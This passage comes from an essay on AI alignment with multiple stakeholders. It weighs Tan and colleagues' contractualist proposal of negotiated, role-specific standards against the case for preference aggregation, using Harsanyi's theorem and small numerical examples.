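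Tan and colleagues conclude that developers should align each AI system with standards suited to its role. A good tutor, for example, doesn't just hand over the answers, even if the pupil would prefer that. They also conclude that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. This approach is contractualist, meaning that it bases principles on what people with different aims could agree to. In the burger case, people might agree that an assistant should remind the user of the earlier request and then do as they ask. Tan and colleagues still consider learned rewards appropriate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to weigh their values against one another.

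### The reply on behalf of aggregation

Agreed standards don't remove conflicts between people. Parents may agree that an AI tutor should be honest and encouraging but disagree about how strict it should be, or what it should tell a pupil whose essay is bad. Someone has to choose a procedure for settling these disagreements, which brings back the problems of aggregation. Requiring unanimity favours whoever likes the status quo, majority votes on rules can form cycles just as votes on responses can, and the result of bargaining depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree.

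Harsanyi's theorem also applies to a system that follows agreed standards. If the system satisfies the VNM axioms and the Pareto condition, it acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of people's utilities. A rule that makes Ana and Ben take the train implies that a unit of Ben's utility counts for at most 4/3 of a unit of Ana's, even if no one discussed weights. Danan and colleagues' result extends this to people with incomplete preferences. The defender of aggregation would rather state the weights openly, so that people can object to them.

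Separate standards for separate roles can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose a housing system counts Ana's gains double and a medical system counts Ben's double. The housing system can give Ana 3 or Ben 5, and it chooses Ana because 2 × 3 is more than 5. The medical system can give Ana 5 or Ben 3, and it chooses Ben for the same reason. Ana and Ben each end up with 3, but they would each have had 5 if both systems had chosen the other person. Using the same weights in both systems would prevent this.

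Critics of aggregation can reject one of the theorem's premises. Tan and colleagues reject completeness, and the work on changing preferences gives a reason to doubt the Pareto condition. If a system has manipulated everyone into wanting the same thing, their agreement is a poor reason to provide it. Both objections are serious, but a system with an incomplete ranking still has to act, and people still need a way to decide which preferences to discount.

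A defender of aggregation can also accept much of the case for agreed standards. Tan and colleagues object that optimising aggregate preferences is computationally intractable and gives people a reason to misreport what they want. Those are good reasons for a system to follow fixed rules from day to day, but people could still use a sum of utilities to choose the rules.

The two views differ over how to judge a rule. Suppose a rule costs Ben 50 and gives 100 other people 1 each. The sum of utilities favours it, but Ben could reasonably refuse to agree. If nobody knew which of the 101 people would bear the cost, each would expect to gain about 0.5, and all of them might accept. Contractualists therefore have to say whether people should agree on the rules before or after they know who will lose. If people agree beforehand and maximise expected utility, they are in the position of Harsanyi's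 impartial observer and, like him, judge rules by the sum of utilities.
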